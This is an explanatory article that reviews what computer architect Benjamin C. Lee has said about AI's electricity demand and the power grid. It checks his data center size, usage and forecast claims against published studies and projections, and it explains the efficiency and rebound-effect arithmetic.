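# Benjamin C. Lee on AI's electricity demand and the power grid

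## Lee's role and the record of what he has said

Benjamin C. Lee is a computer architect, an engineer who designs processors, memory systems and the data centers that house them. He is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), where he belongs to two departments, computer and information science and electrical and systems engineering. Since 2023 he has explained to reporters, podcast hosts and Penn's own publications why artificial intelligence uses so much electricity and what that means for the power grid. The subject drew wide attention after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Technology companies began building data centers faster than some regions could add power plants and transmission lines. NewsData's *People in Power*, a podcast for the energy industry, introduces Lee as one of a "handful of people in the country" who work between the power companies and the technology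 companies.

### Posts and ties

Lee's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a Harvard doctorate in 2008, a postdoctoral post at Microsoft Research, ten years on the faculty of Duke University and the Penn professorship from 2020. He has long been interested in saving power. A 2010 paper he co-wrote looked at running web search on the small processors used in mobile devices, and two papers from 2012 dealt with memory chips whose energy use would follow their workload. He is therefore most authoritative on what happens inside a data center. Power grids and demand forecasts are outside his original field, and he relies more on other people's numbers when he discusses them.

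Lee has been a visiting researcher at two of the companies he talks about. He was at Meta from 2021 to 2023, then joined Google's Global Infrastructure Group in August 2024 and was still there in August 2026. Penn Engineering lists the Google post beside his professorship. The post gives him inside knowledge that few academics have, but it ties him to a company whose data centers he comments on. Google also helped fund his research with two awards between 2009 and 2012.

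Audiences are not always told about Lee's Google post. The hosts of his two longest podcast interviews mentioned it at the start. NPR's *How is the tech industry thinking about AI's environmental impact?* (2025) told listeners that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta give money to NPR, but introduced Lee only as someone who studies computer architecture at Penn. He doubted there that the big operators could keep their net-zero pledges, which was hardly favorable to Google. The tie deserves more thought where he praises the efficiency of the largest data centers using a figure from Google.

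His main research project on the subject is Carbon Connect, which he directs with David Brooks of Harvard. The US National Science Foundation is giving it $12 million from 2024 to 2029, including $4.2 million for Penn. Lee names the other partners as Caltech, Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Ohio State and Yale in a dated log of his work and press appearances that he keeps on a University of Pennsylvania website (2025). The project covers everything from chip manufacturing to the daily running of data centers. It counts both operational carbon emissions, which come from generating the electricity that computers use, and embodied emissions, which come from making the hardware.

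Lee also wants Carbon Connect to shape the public story about what is possible, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Be Energy Efficient?*, an article about a workshop he ran with the Penn economist Arthur van Benthem. He grants that the problems are significant but thinks the press has dwelt on them, while research could "bend the curve on our carbon footprint." So when he talks to reporters, he is partly making the case for a research program that includes his own work, which is relevant to judging his optimism but doesn't make it wrong.

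In his other public role, he chaired a November 2024 workshop on AI and data center electricity use for the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. By August 2026 he was also founding director of the Penn Center for Sustainable AI Systems, according to *AI Data Centers*, a webinar announcement from the Mack Institute. In *Sustainable Computing at Scale*, he had proposed a center with much the same purpose. Its five lines of research were more efficient computation, better cooling, flexible energy supply, data centers that adjust their electricity use to help the grid, and the reuse and recycling of hardware.

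### The terms he uses

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity, and engineers give it in megawatts (MW) for anything the size of a data center. Energy is the amount used over time, in megawatt-hours (MWh):

energy = power × time

A data center that draws a steady 50 MW uses 50 MWh of energy in an hour and about 438,000 MWh in a year. The power it draws from the grid at a given moment is its load. A utility has to build lines and transformers for the highest load, even if that load lasts only an hour, while fuel use and emissions depend on the energy used. Lee also distinguishes power from energy in Latitude Media's *Will inference move to the edge?*, an episode of the energy podcast *Catalyst*. He says data center designers worry mostly about power, because it determines the wiring and cooling, while phone designers worry about energy, because using it drains the battery.

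In *The Hidden Costs of AI*, an interview for the university's news service, Penn Today, Lee described three stages of AI computing (Magubane, 2023). The first is cleaning and organizing the data. The second is training, which sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. The third is inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests from people or other software.

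Training and inference place very different demands on a data center. In training, operators split an enormous dataset among many thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. Each GPU trains on its own slice, and all of them periodically exchange results. They need to be close together because exchanging results over a distance is slow and costly. Inference takes far fewer GPUs. Lee told *Catalyst* that one GPU probably handles a question to a chatbot, or perhaps eight in a single machine.

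Lee divides the places where computing happens into three types. Hyperscale data centers, run by companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, hold hundreds of thousands of machines. Edge data centers are smaller and closer to their users, perhaps in the same city, so answers travel a shorter distance. The third type is the user's own device, such as a phone, tablet or laptop. No agreed size separates hyperscale from edge, but Shayle Kann, who hosts *Catalyst*, put the line at 100 MW for the sake of the conversation.

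Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers. Lee puts Google's at close to 1.1. At that ratio, a site with 100 MW of computers draws 110 MW, and the extra 10 MW goes to cooling and losses in power delivery. Smaller operators usually have higher ratios. PUE doesn't measure how efficiently the computers use their power, so a building full of wasteful chips can still score well. Dion Harris of the chipmaker Nvidia made a related point when he appeared with Lee on the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast *Why AI Consumes So Much Energy*. He said the industry cut its overheads in the 2010s by watching PUE and now has to look at how much work the computers do for their power.

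Interconnection is the study, approval and construction needed to connect a new power plant or a large customer to the grid. It can take years, and a Knowledge at Wharton article gives an average of more than five, which is the article's figure rather than Lee's.

### What he said, and in what form

Lee explained his views at length in three interviews. In the Penn Today interview, he described a shift in AI from the heroic effort of training one model, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, toward everyday inference inside products such as search engines. On the Kleinman Center's podcast eighteen months later, he called much of the new construction speculative because nobody yet knew how far people would take up AI, and he said the split of energy between training and inference was unclear. He also defended the spending, arguing that researchers whose model fails should not have to wonder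 whether another 20 MW would have made it work. He expected the savings to come later, once engineers knew which workloads to optimize for. In the *Catalyst* interview, he discussed whether inference could move out of the hyperscale sites.

Some numbers in these transcripts come from other speakers and are easy to credit to Lee by mistake. In the Penn Today interview, his colleague Deep Jariwala made the most alarming claims, that computers use 20–25% of the world's energy supply and that computing could need all the power people produce by 2040. In the Kleinman Center's podcast, Harris put AI at about 12% of data center electricity, and the host, Andy Stone, gave the forecast of doubling demand.

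Short quotations carry a different risk, because a journalist chooses them and writes the sentences around them. The NPR host, Emily Kwong, told listeners that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had learned from the output of other language models, and that Lee calls this a mixture of experts. In the clip that follows, Lee instead describes a system made of smaller expert models, with each request sent to the right one so that an answer takes less energy. Learning from another model's output is called distillation, and Lee lists the two techniques separately in his log. A summary can also make a claim sound more certain. Lee said of the net-zero goals, "I don't see how you can." Penn Today, pointing its readers to the NPR story, reported him as saying that companies "can't" achieve them.

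For several of Lee's appearances, the public record is a recording and a blurb written by someone else. KCBS Radio, a San Francisco station, introduces its interview with a warning, in the station's words rather than Lee's, that AI will cause irreversible environmental damage if left unchecked. NewsData's summary, which is a fair guide to his opinion but not a quotation, reports that Lee doubts time-of-use rates, electricity prices that vary with the hour, will help much in the near future. The article by the news site Technical.ly Philly is best known for a phrase in its headline, "One of the defining challenges of my career," which Penn Today's *Penn professor on gen AI's rapacious use of energy* repeats.

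Lee wrote his log himself, so it fills some of these gaps. He left no note about *Environment in the Era of AI* (2025), an episode of The Looking Glass, a podcast from the *SAIS Review of International Affairs*. After appearing on WHYY's *Should we welcome AI data centers?*, a Philadelphia radio program, he wrote that energy supply "will constrain datacenters and determine AI's future." On Technical.ly, he added that sustainable data centers probably need carbon-free generation, storage and flexible scheduling together.

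The log also settles some dates, but it must be read with care because Lee often posted weeks after publication. He logged a December 2023 *Business Insider* article in mid-January, for example. On 29 May 2024, however, he wrote that he had been on KCBS "this morning," which rules out the June date sometimes given for that interview. NPR broadcast his net-zero remark on 30 March 2025, and WRVO (2025) and other public stations repeated it in a text they carried in May. The *Catalyst* page has no date, but Kann describes 2035 as ten years off and Lee mentions GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The conversation most likely took place in the last months of that year.

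Since then he has spoken mostly in short pieces. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Here's how Penn faculty are finding ways to make AI more sustainable* printed parts of a written statement in which he asked for better "power accounting and transparency" and for models that need fewer calculations. Jander (2026), in *Q&A*, interviewed him by email for the research firm Futuriom, which sells his answers to subscribers. He has also begun discussing data centers in orbit. He told Scientific American that they would benefit from continuous solar energy, and he discussed the difficulties in *SpaceX Wants to Blast Data Centers Into Orbit*, a video interview with The Wall Street Journal. He was also a guest on an episode about the idea on Science Friday, a US radio program.

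| Date | Appearance | Form of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2023 | Penn Today, by Magubane | Full text of the interview |
| 22 April 2024 | Technical.ly Philly | News article; a phrase from Lee in the headline |
| 29 May 2024 | KCBS Radio | Audio and the station's summary |
| 24 September 2024 | Kleinman Center for Energy Policy | Full transcript |
| 6 January 2025 | The Looking Glass | Audio and a biography |
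| 30 March 2025 | NPR | Transcript with four short clips of Lee |
| 7 May 2025 | NPR's web text, on WRVO | Written quotation |
| August 2025 | WHYY | Audio, the host's summary, Lee's log entry |
| August 2025 | Knowledge at Wharton | A few quotations |
| Probably late 2025 | *Catalyst*, from Latitude Media | Full transcript |
| February 2026 | The Daily Pennsylvanian | Excerpts from a written statement |
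| March 2026 | Futuriom, by Jander | Email interview behind a paywall |
| 5 August 2026 | Mack Institute webinar | Announcement with the panel's questions |
| Undated | NewsData | Audio and the host's summary |
| Undated | Science Friday | Audio and a guest biography |

### What his claims rest on

Some of Lee's claims rest on measurements. In 2023 he told Penn Today that a data center draws 20 to 40 MW, a figure that described existing facilities and that anyone with the records could check. But such figures can become outdated. Two years later he wrote in his log that Meta's sites had "only" used tens of megawatts when he studied them, while newer ones used many hundreds.

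Forecasts are weaker support because they depend on how many people will use AI, how fast chips improve and what companies decide to build. Lee acknowledged his uncertainty about how many people will use AI when he told Kann, "My crystal ball is as cloudy as anyone else's." His doubt about net-zero goals is also a forecast, and he tied it to the investment plans of the time, so it might no longer hold if those plans change.

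Engineering analysis is based on how equipment behaves. For example, training needs its GPUs close together and answering a chatbot query does not, because of how the software divides the work. Such a claim can be sound before anybody has built the system it describes, but it cannot show that building the system would be profitable. Lee's estimate that most inference could run at edge sites by 2035 draws on this reasoning, but the number is a guess, and he gave it only after Kann promised not to hold him to it.

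## Measurements of how much electricity data centers draw

Lee told Magubane in March 2023 that a data center draws 20 to 40 MW and that its processors are busy most of the time. By his account, a 20 MW site therefore draws about 20 MW around the clock, enough for roughly 16,000 households. He also said that the power use and carbon emissions of data centers doubled between 2017 and 2020. He named no sources, but most of the background is in papers he wrote with colleagues at Meta and elsewhere.

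The household figure is easy to check:

20 MW × 8,760 hours = 175,200 MWh a year

175,200 MWh ÷ 16,000 households ≈ 11 MWh per household

The US Energy Information Administration put the average residential customer's use at between 10 and 11 MWh a year in the early 2020s, so Lee's conversion is sound. But it assumes that the site draws 20 MW every hour, and it may draw less. *Carbon Explorer* (Acun, Maeng and colleagues, 2022), which Lee co-wrote, describes hyperscale data centers as "provisioned for 20 to 40 MW." Provisioned power is the most that a site's equipment can deliver. Operators leave some headroom, so the average load is usually lower.

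### Busy processors and steady power

Lee conflated two claims when he said that data centers operate at full utilization. The claim that a site's load hardly changes has much better support than the claim that its processors always have work.

Acun and colleagues averaged three months of data from Meta and compared it with records that Google had published. Processor use varied over the day by about 20% at a typical Meta data center and 15% at Google, as people went online and offline. Yet the energy demand of a whole data center varied by only about 4%.

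The gap exists largely because a server uses a lot of power even when it has nothing to do. Acun and colleagues treat server power as a straight line:

server power = idle power + (full-load power − idle power) × utilization

Suppose a server draws 100 watts when idle and 200 watts at full load. If its utilization falls from 80% to 60%, it does a quarter less work, but its power falls only from 180 to 160 watts, or about 11%. Operators also fill quiet hours with other jobs. *Sustainable AI*, another Meta study that Lee co-wrote with Wu, Raghavendra and others, reports that the company frees up to 25% of its web servers at off-peak times and can use them for training.

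In the same study, Wu and colleagues examined tens of thousands of experimental training runs, and in most of them the GPUs were only 30–50% utilized. Production systems may do better than these research jobs, but 100% utilization is clearly too high as a general figure. The load is also steady only from hour to hour, since large training jobs can make power draw swing within seconds.

### What doubled between 2017 and 2020

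Eight months after the interview, Lee and his co-authors wrote in *Carbon Responder* (Xing, Acun and colleagues, 2023) that energy consumption had doubled over those years for "technology companies, such as Google and Meta," a narrower claim about a few very large firms. Other figures support it. *Carbon Connect* (Lee, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) calculates that electricity use at Google, Meta and Microsoft grew by 25% a year from 2015 to 2021, a rate that nearly doubles consumption in three years (1.25³ ≈ 1.95). *Beyond Efficiency* (2024), by researchers at Meta, reports that the same three companies' use more than doubled between 2017 and 2021.

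For the United States as a whole, the claim looks too strong. The main historical series, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, shows a steep rise in the early 2000s and little change for most of the 2010s, when better cooling, power management and server use offset the growth in computing. The laboratory's 2024 report puts US data centers at about 60 terawatt-hours (TWh, equal to a million MWh) a year from 2014 to 2016, 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. Growth from 2018 to 2023 was slower at the start than at the end and averaged about 18% a year, a rate that would come to roughly 65% over three years.

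The large companies' electricity use grew faster than the national total partly because they took over work that others had done in their own computer rooms. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) cites Berkeley figures showing that internal data centers' share of server electricity fell from more than 60% in 2014 to just under 10% by 2023. So some of the doubling at Google and Meta came from work that moved out of less efficient buildings, and it added nothing to the national total.

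World figures don't settle the matter. Acun and colleagues cite an estimate of 205 TWh for 2018, and *Beyond Efficiency* cites one of 460 TWh for 2022 from the International Energy Agency (IEA), but combining them would be risky because different groups produced them. Lee's statement about emissions has even less support, because the sentence in *Carbon Responder* covers only energy. Emissions also depend on which power plants supply the electricity and on how much credit a company takes for the renewable energy it buys.

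### The two studies at Meta

In his Latitude Media interview, Lee cited two studies from his time at Meta. He said the first found that the energy for AI was split roughly equally among preparing data, training and inference. In that study, Wu and colleagues measured energy use for six AI models that Meta was running in its products. Five recommended or ranked content, and the sixth translated text.

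The split into rough thirds describes only one of the recommendation models, and the exact shares were 31% for data, 29% for experimentation and training, and 40% for inference. Lee and colleagues later gave a nearly identical split of 30%, 30% and 40% for all of Meta's AI energy, but the original paper does not support that claim. For the company's AI equipment as a whole, Wu and colleagues report power capacity rather than energy use, and inference has a much larger share of that capacity.

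| What Wu and colleagues report | Data | Experimentation and training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy for one recommendation model | 31% | 29% | 40% |
| Power capacity of Meta's AI equipment | Not separated | 30% | 70% |
| Operational carbon of the translation model | Not separated | 35% | 65% |
| Operational carbon of the recommendation models | Not separated | About half | About half |

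The rows measure different things, so they cannot be averaged, but none shows training far exceeding inference. Lee agreed when Kann suggested that AI computing was still mostly training. Lee may have been right about the companies competing to build chatbots, but his own study suggests otherwise for Meta.

Meta's numbers are probably a poor guide to the industry today. At the time, the company mainly used AI to choose what to show billions of users, which required trillions of predictions a day. Fresh data arrived constantly, and Meta retrained some models every hour. A company that sells a chatbot might instead spend months training one very large model and then run it for its customers. The split between training and inference depends on how popular the chatbot becomes, because each request adds to the electricity used for inference, while the electricity used to train that version stays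 the same. Lee told Kann that the fractions were "evolving rapidly."

Lee described the second study as covering 15 Meta data centers from before generative AI, with sizes of 15 to 50 MW. The nearest published match is *Carbon Explorer*, but it covers 13 US locations and gives a range of 20 to 40 MW. Lee could have been thinking of another paper or of internal data. The two ranges do overlap, and size was a background detail in *Carbon Explorer*, which was a planning study. Acun and colleagues combined the hourly power use of Meta's sites with hourly output from local grids to find the mix of wind, solar, batteries and rescheduled computing with the lowest total emissions.

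Wu and colleagues put the electricity use of all Meta's data centers at 7.17 million MWh in 2020, an average load of a little over 800 MW. By comparison, Lee now speaks of single training sites of 1,000 MW.

### The 403 data centers

The best recent check on Lee's sizes is the study by Guidi and colleagues, a team from Harvard, UCLA and other institutions, which appeared in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026. They started with 675 US hyperscale data centers from a private company's database and kept the 403 whose floor area they could confirm with maps and satellite images. The database gave the power capacity of all but six, and they estimated those from floor area, climate and grid region. They then calculated a year's electricity use, from May 2024 to April 2025:

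electricity used = capacity × 8,760 hours × average load as a share of capacity

The sites had an average capacity of 39.9 MW, including cooling and other overheads. In the central case, Guidi and colleagues assumed an average load of 58% of capacity:

403 × 39.9 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.58 ≈ 82 million MWh, or 82 TWh

The main estimate is 1.8% of US electricity. Assuming loads from 48% to 70% of capacity gives 68 to 99 TWh, or 1.5–2.2% of the national total. Nobody metered the buildings for this study, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the capacity data and the assumed load.

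The median large data center had a capacity of 36 MW, still within the range of 20 to 40 MW that Lee had given two years earlier, although many were larger. His assumption about load fits the data less well. At 58% of capacity, a 20 MW site would draw 11.6 MW on average, as much as about 9,300 households instead of 16,000. If he meant 20 MW of actual load, his household figure is unaffected. Average draw also varies widely between states. In the central case, Virginia's 142 sites draw about 17 MW each and Nebraska's eight about 50 MW.

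The 1.8% figure covers a sample of hyperscale sites that Guidi and colleagues estimate accounts for 56–82% of the electricity used by all US hyperscale sites. It includes ordinary cloud computing, which they could not separate from AI. The IEA estimates that all US data centers used about 200 TWh in 2024. An earlier study from Guidi's group, *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024), covered 2,132 data centers of various sizes and estimated that they used more than 4% of US electricity.

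These totals also help to check claims by Dion Harris of Nvidia and by Lee's colleague Deep Jariwala. On the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast, Harris put data centers at 1–2% of the world's electricity. His figure of 12% for AI's share of data center electricity is plausible for 2024. Lee and colleagues cite 10–15% for AI's share of Google's energy use, though that covers only one company.

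Jariwala's claim that computers consume 20–25% of the world's energy supply is much harder to defend. He meant all computers, including those in homes and offices, and all energy, including fuel for cars and heating as well as electricity. Even so, Lee and colleagues cite estimates that all information and communication technology causes 2.1–3.9% of greenhouse gas emissions. *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* (2026) reports a United Nations projection that data centers will use nearly 3% of the world's electricity in 2030.

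Lee's 2023 range does not hold for the newest sites. A 1,000 MW training site of the kind he described to Kann would have about 28 times the capacity of the median site in the 2026 study. Running at full capacity all year, it would use 8.76 TWh, nearly as much as Guidi and colleagues estimate for all 38 sites they studied in Ohio. At 58% of capacity, it would use 5.1 TWh, more than they estimate for their 22 sites in Texas. A few sites of this size would change the national total in a way that could not be predicted from the typical data center.

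### What companies do not disclose

Guidi and colleagues had to assume an average load because operators rarely publish detailed information about their sites. They also keep private what kind of work each building does. Without that information or a PUE for each site, outsiders cannot work out how much electricity goes to AI and how much to cooling. Researchers who buy data from private providers often cannot share it, which makes their results hard for others to check. Co-author Falco Bargagli Stoffi argues in UCLA's *These U.S. data centers use four times the power used in LA* that better public information would help communities and policymakers judge the effects of the industry's growth.

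Working inside a company solves only part of this problem. Xing and colleagues had records from Meta's own data centers but reported power in an internal unit instead of watts. To protect confidentiality, they took performance figures for services that respond to users in real time from an older published study. Their paper shows how Meta might shift its load but not how many megawatts are involved.

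In The Daily Pennsylvanian, Lee called for better power accounting and transparency, which are two separate requests. *Carbon Connect*, a paper by Lee and colleagues, explains the accounting. It calls for tools that track the energy used by each computing task and match it with hourly data on the grid's renewable supply. Operators could then see which tasks use the most energy and which cause the most emissions.

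Many tasks share one machine, so somebody has to decide how to divide its idle power among them. Lee and colleagues suggest the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that assigns each task the average of the power it adds, over every order in which the tasks could arrive. Suppose a server draws 100 watts when idle, task A adds 60 and task B adds 20. If A arrives first, it accounts for 160 watts and B for 20. If B arrives first, it accounts for 120 watts and A for 60. Averaging the two cases gives A 110 watts and B 70, which add up to the full 180.

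Data center operators can measure their electricity use directly. Emissions from making the chips are harder to count because the data come from many suppliers, and Lee said on the Kleinman Center's podcast that the methods for counting these emissions are still "rather immature."

Better records of electricity use would help a data center operator even if kept private. But a utility planning a new power line, or a town deciding whether to approve a data center, needs the company to publish at least the site's capacity and actual load. States are applying some pressure to disclose this information. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has proposed that data center developers pay for their own power and commit to strict transparency standards.

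## Forecasts of demand, efficiency gains and the rebound in use

Even full disclosure would cover only the data centers that already exist. Utilities take years to add power plants and transmission lines, so they also have to guess how much electricity future data centers will draw. Lee has often explained why that is hard, but he has not offered his own load forecast.

### Why Lee finds demand hard to predict

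The speculative construction that Lee described on the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast in 2024 was meant for inference. Companies were adding AI to search engines and office software, so people could use more AI without choosing to open a chatbot.

About a year later, he told Latitude Media that the cost of training was perhaps leveling off, so inference would have to go "way up" to justify the spending and the optimism about AI. Heavy inference would show that people and companies had really adopted the technology.

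Lee expects software to generate most inference, which could increase the amount of inference because programs aren't limited by typing speed as people are. An email program that drafts replies, or a search engine that summarizes web pages, can send requests to a model all day. He also described how data centers could end up underused if developers ran out of training data or found that larger models bring diminishing returns. GPUs bought for training would then be free for inference, and companies would struggle to justify building more data centers. Lee put no date or probability on either outcome.

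Lee comes closest to a forecast in *Carbon Connect*, where he and his colleagues test how much renewable energy computing would need if its energy demand grew by 10–25% a year. They took those rates from the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry group.

### What the published ranges assume

Two of the main US projections are based on different evidence. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counts computer equipment, while the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, counts construction projects.

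In December 2024 the Berkeley team projected that data centers would use 6.7–12% of US electricity by 2028. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) extended the projection to 2030 in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, with a central estimate of 11.8%, or 649 TWh, and a range of 9.5–15.3%. They combined actual and expected shipments of servers and AI chips with estimates of each machine's power draw, then added cooling and other overheads.

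With the other assumptions held fixed, the 2030 figure falls to 578 TWh if there are 15% fewer AI chips, and to 590 TWh if the chips last four years instead of five. In the central case, the servers that run inference use 20% of their computing capability on average in 2030 and draw 20% of their rated power when idle. Raising both percentages to 30% adds 133 TWh, the biggest change. A company that knows how many chips it has bought still cannot be sure how much electricity they will use, because that depends partly on how heavily customers use them.

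EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) gives a range of 9–17% by 2030. In the low case, companies finish most projects now under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. In the high case, they finish all the projects in both groups and 30% of early-stage projects. The width of the range therefore comes mainly from the speculative construction that Lee described.

The percentages are not directly comparable because Smith and colleagues assume higher national electricity use than EPRI does. EPRI's 17% is 790 TWh, while Berkeley's 15.3% is 843 TWh.

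EPRI has also raised its forecast a great deal. In May 2024 its range for 2030 was 4.6–9.1%, according to S&P Global (2024), so the new range starts at about the top of the old one. Reuters' *Data centers could use 9% of US electricity by 2030* (2024) gives the growth rates behind the earlier range as 3.7–15% a year, depending on AI adoption and the efficiency of new sites. EPRI attributes the increase mainly to a surge in projects announced or under construction, which is better evidence of what companies intend than of how much people will use AI.

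By contrast, the IEA has barely changed its central projection for the world. Its *Energy demand from AI* projected that data centers would use 945 TWh in 2030, with alternative cases for faster AI uptake, greater efficiency and tighter bottlenecks. Its 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projects 950 TWh, or about 3% of the world's electricity. Investment has boomed since the first projection, but shortages of grid connections, power equipment and memory chips have made much faster growth before 2030 less likely.

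| Projection | Where and when | Result | What mainly sets the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley's 2024 report | US, 2028 | 6.7–12% | High or low values for every assumption at once |
| Smith and colleagues | US, 2030 | 9.5–15.3% (521–843 TWh) | Number, lifetime and workload of AI chips |
| EPRI in 2024, from S&P Global | US, 2030 | 4.6–9.1% | AI adoption and efficiency |
| EPRI in 2026 | US, 2030 | 9–17% (380–790 TWh) | Share of planned projects that companies finish |
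| IEA in 2026 | World, 2030 | About 3% (950 TWh) | Central case only |

The growth rates that Lee and colleagues borrowed look reasonable beside these figures. The IEA's central projection works out at about 14% a year from 2025, and Berkeley's at about 23% a year from 2024. But they also repeat a much less plausible projection from the same industry group, that information and communication technology will use more than 100 exajoules of energy a year within a decade. As electricity, that is about 27,800 TWh, or nearly nine-tenths of the world electricity use that the IEA's figures imply for 2030. Even if the 100 exajoules includes heat lost at power plants, the projection is hard to believe.

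On the Kleinman Center's podcast, Stone cited an IEA forecast that data center electricity use would double by 2026 and perhaps double again by the end of the decade. That forecast has not come true either. The IEA now puts world data center use at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% in a year, and expects it not to double from that level until 2030.

### The case that forecasts run high

*Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) argues in detail against the US forecasts. London Economics International, a consultancy, wrote it for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which has fought new gas plants and pipelines and so had an interest in a low estimate. The arguments can still be checked.

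Incentives can inflate forecasts of electricity demand. A developer can ask several utilities to supply the same data center, since a request costs little and usually comes before any large financial commitment. A utility that owns its power plants earns a return on what it builds, so it has little reason to be skeptical of these requests. If the data center never arrives, the utility's other customers may have to pay for the unused equipment.

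London Economics then tested the forecasts against the supply of chips. It added up the data center forecasts of grid operators and utilities covering 77% of the US power sector, using the low case where there was one, and got 57 gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW) of new demand from 2025 to 2030. It estimated that the world's chipmakers could supply enough AI chips over those years for only 63 GW of new data centers. To meet the forecasts, the United States would need about 90% of those chips, although it accounts for less than half of global chip demand today.

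This test depends heavily on how fast chip production can grow. London Economics assumed 10.7% a year, which is quick for the semiconductor industry as a whole but probably too slow for AI chips. According to the IEA, electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose by 50% in 2025 alone. Smith and colleagues also work from chip shipments, and their central case implies nearly as much growth as London Economics thought impossible:

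(649 − 192) million MWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 52,000 MW, or 52 GW

The comparison is rough because 52 GW is average load for the whole country, while 57 GW is forecast demand in about three-quarters of it. The shipment forecasts could also be too high. Still, a chip shortage now looks like a weak reason to dismiss the demand forecasts.

The argument about duplicate requests is stronger. EPRI itself warns against treating announced capacity as a forecast of peak load, because new sites take several years to fill and usually peak well below their stated maximum.

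The best evidence that demand is keeping pace comes from actual use. Data center electricity use rose 17% in 2025, matching the IEA's projections. The IEA also reports that the major model providers had three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times the revenue. These figures are more direct evidence on Lee's condition than new buildings are. The US evidence is a little weaker. Smith and colleagues put 2024 use at 192 TWh, the low end of Berkeley's earlier estimate, partly because suppliers had shipped fewer GPUs than the earlier data showed. Construction depends increasingly on outside investors, so it could slow if they lose confidence.

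Ordinary chatbot questions cannot account for the growth that forecasters expect. The IEA calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centers use now. Video generation, step-by-step reasoning and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. Kauf (2026) concludes in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, that current investment implies a surge in such uses. That supports Lee's distinction between requests that people type and requests that software generates, but it also means the forecasts depend on habits that are still forming.

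### Many small gains

Lee expects engineers to make AI much more efficient. In his statement to The Daily Pennsylvanian, he separated software that reaches accurate answers with fewer calculations from specialized hardware that uses less energy for each calculation. The savings multiply:

energy per task = calculations per task × energy per calculation

Halving both would cut the energy for a task to a quarter. On the Kleinman Center's podcast, Lee also mentioned shrinking models by quantization, which stores their numbers with fewer bits. As language models mature, he said, companies might be able to update them a little at a time and train less, although image and video models could increase training again. He expects large savings once workloads settle, because computer engineers have a long record of turning small yearly gains into very large ones.

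In the Meta study Lee co-wrote, Wu and colleagues describe how engineers cut the power needed to run a translation model by a factor of about 810. Storing results that the model needed repeatedly gave a factor of 6.7, moving from general-purpose processors to GPUs gave another 10.1, and lower numerical precision and better-organized software gave another 12. The starting point was inefficient, so there is little reason to expect another cut of that size. Across Meta's AI systems, improvements averaged 20% every six months. The IEA more recently estimated a much faster rate, with energy per AI task falling at least tenfold a year.

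Efficiency gains can hold total energy use down for years, as they did in the 2010s. According to a table in *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026), world data center use, excluding cryptocurrency, rose from 200 TWh in the mid-2010s to between 240 and 340 TWh in the early 2020s. That is an increase of 20–70%, while internet traffic grew several times over. Growth then accelerated, and US data center use nearly tripled between 2016 and 2023, according to Berkeley Lab (2025).

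Better cooling and larger buildings cannot save operators as much electricity as they did before. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) notes that PUE at hyperscale sites has levelled off at around 1.1. Eliminating the remaining overhead would save such a site only 9% of its electricity (0.1 ÷ 1.1). Most further gains have to come from chips and software, where Lee expects to find them.

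But AI workloads have not stabilized as he hoped. Companies have gone from text chatbots to reasoning models, video and agents in a few years, and each change gives engineers something new to optimize. EPRI thinks efficiency gains may not fully offset the growth of these heavier uses in the near term.

### The rebound effect

Efficiency can also encourage use. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased coal consumption by making coal worth using for more purposes. Economists returned to the idea during the oil crisis of the 1970s and developed the modern notion of a rebound effect (Michigan Public, 2025). A rebound usually cancels only part of the saving. The Jevons paradox is the case in which the rebound exceeds the saving, so total consumption rises.

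The arithmetic is simple:

total energy = tasks × energy per task

Suppose engineers halve both the energy and the cost of a task, and the number of tasks people run is proportional to cost^(−ε), where ε measures how strongly people respond to price. The number of tasks then grows by a factor of 2^ε, and total energy changes by a factor of 2^ε × ½ = 2^(ε−1).

| ε | Tasks | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
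| 0 | 1.00 times as many | 0.50 times as much |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

Total energy rises only if ε is greater than 1. The example also assumes that the whole cost falls by half, which might happen if a model needed half the calculations and therefore half the chips. A chip that saved electricity but cost more to buy would lower the price less and cause a smaller rebound.

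On the podcast, Stone asked Lee whether demand might cancel out the efficiency gains. Lee defended the spending and predicted later savings, but did not say whether those savings would outpace demand.

He is more direct in writing. In *Carbon Connect*, Lee and colleagues ask whether efficient systems will create so much new demand that total carbon emissions rise. They cite research finding that, for other technologies, the rebound cancelled 10–40% of the expected savings. In the example above, that would mean an ε between about 0.14 and 0.49, so total energy use would still fall. But they say nobody had studied the effect for computing, and AI could easily differ from cars or refrigerators.

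Lee and colleagues suspect a strong direct rebound effect in data centers because operators install as many machines as their power supply allows, so more efficient processors lead to more processors. Dion Harris of Nvidia said on the podcast that customers with limited power want the newest chips so they can get more work done. At a site like that, efficiency barely changes the load. It could still save energy overall if the extra work meant that companies needed fewer new data centers elsewhere.

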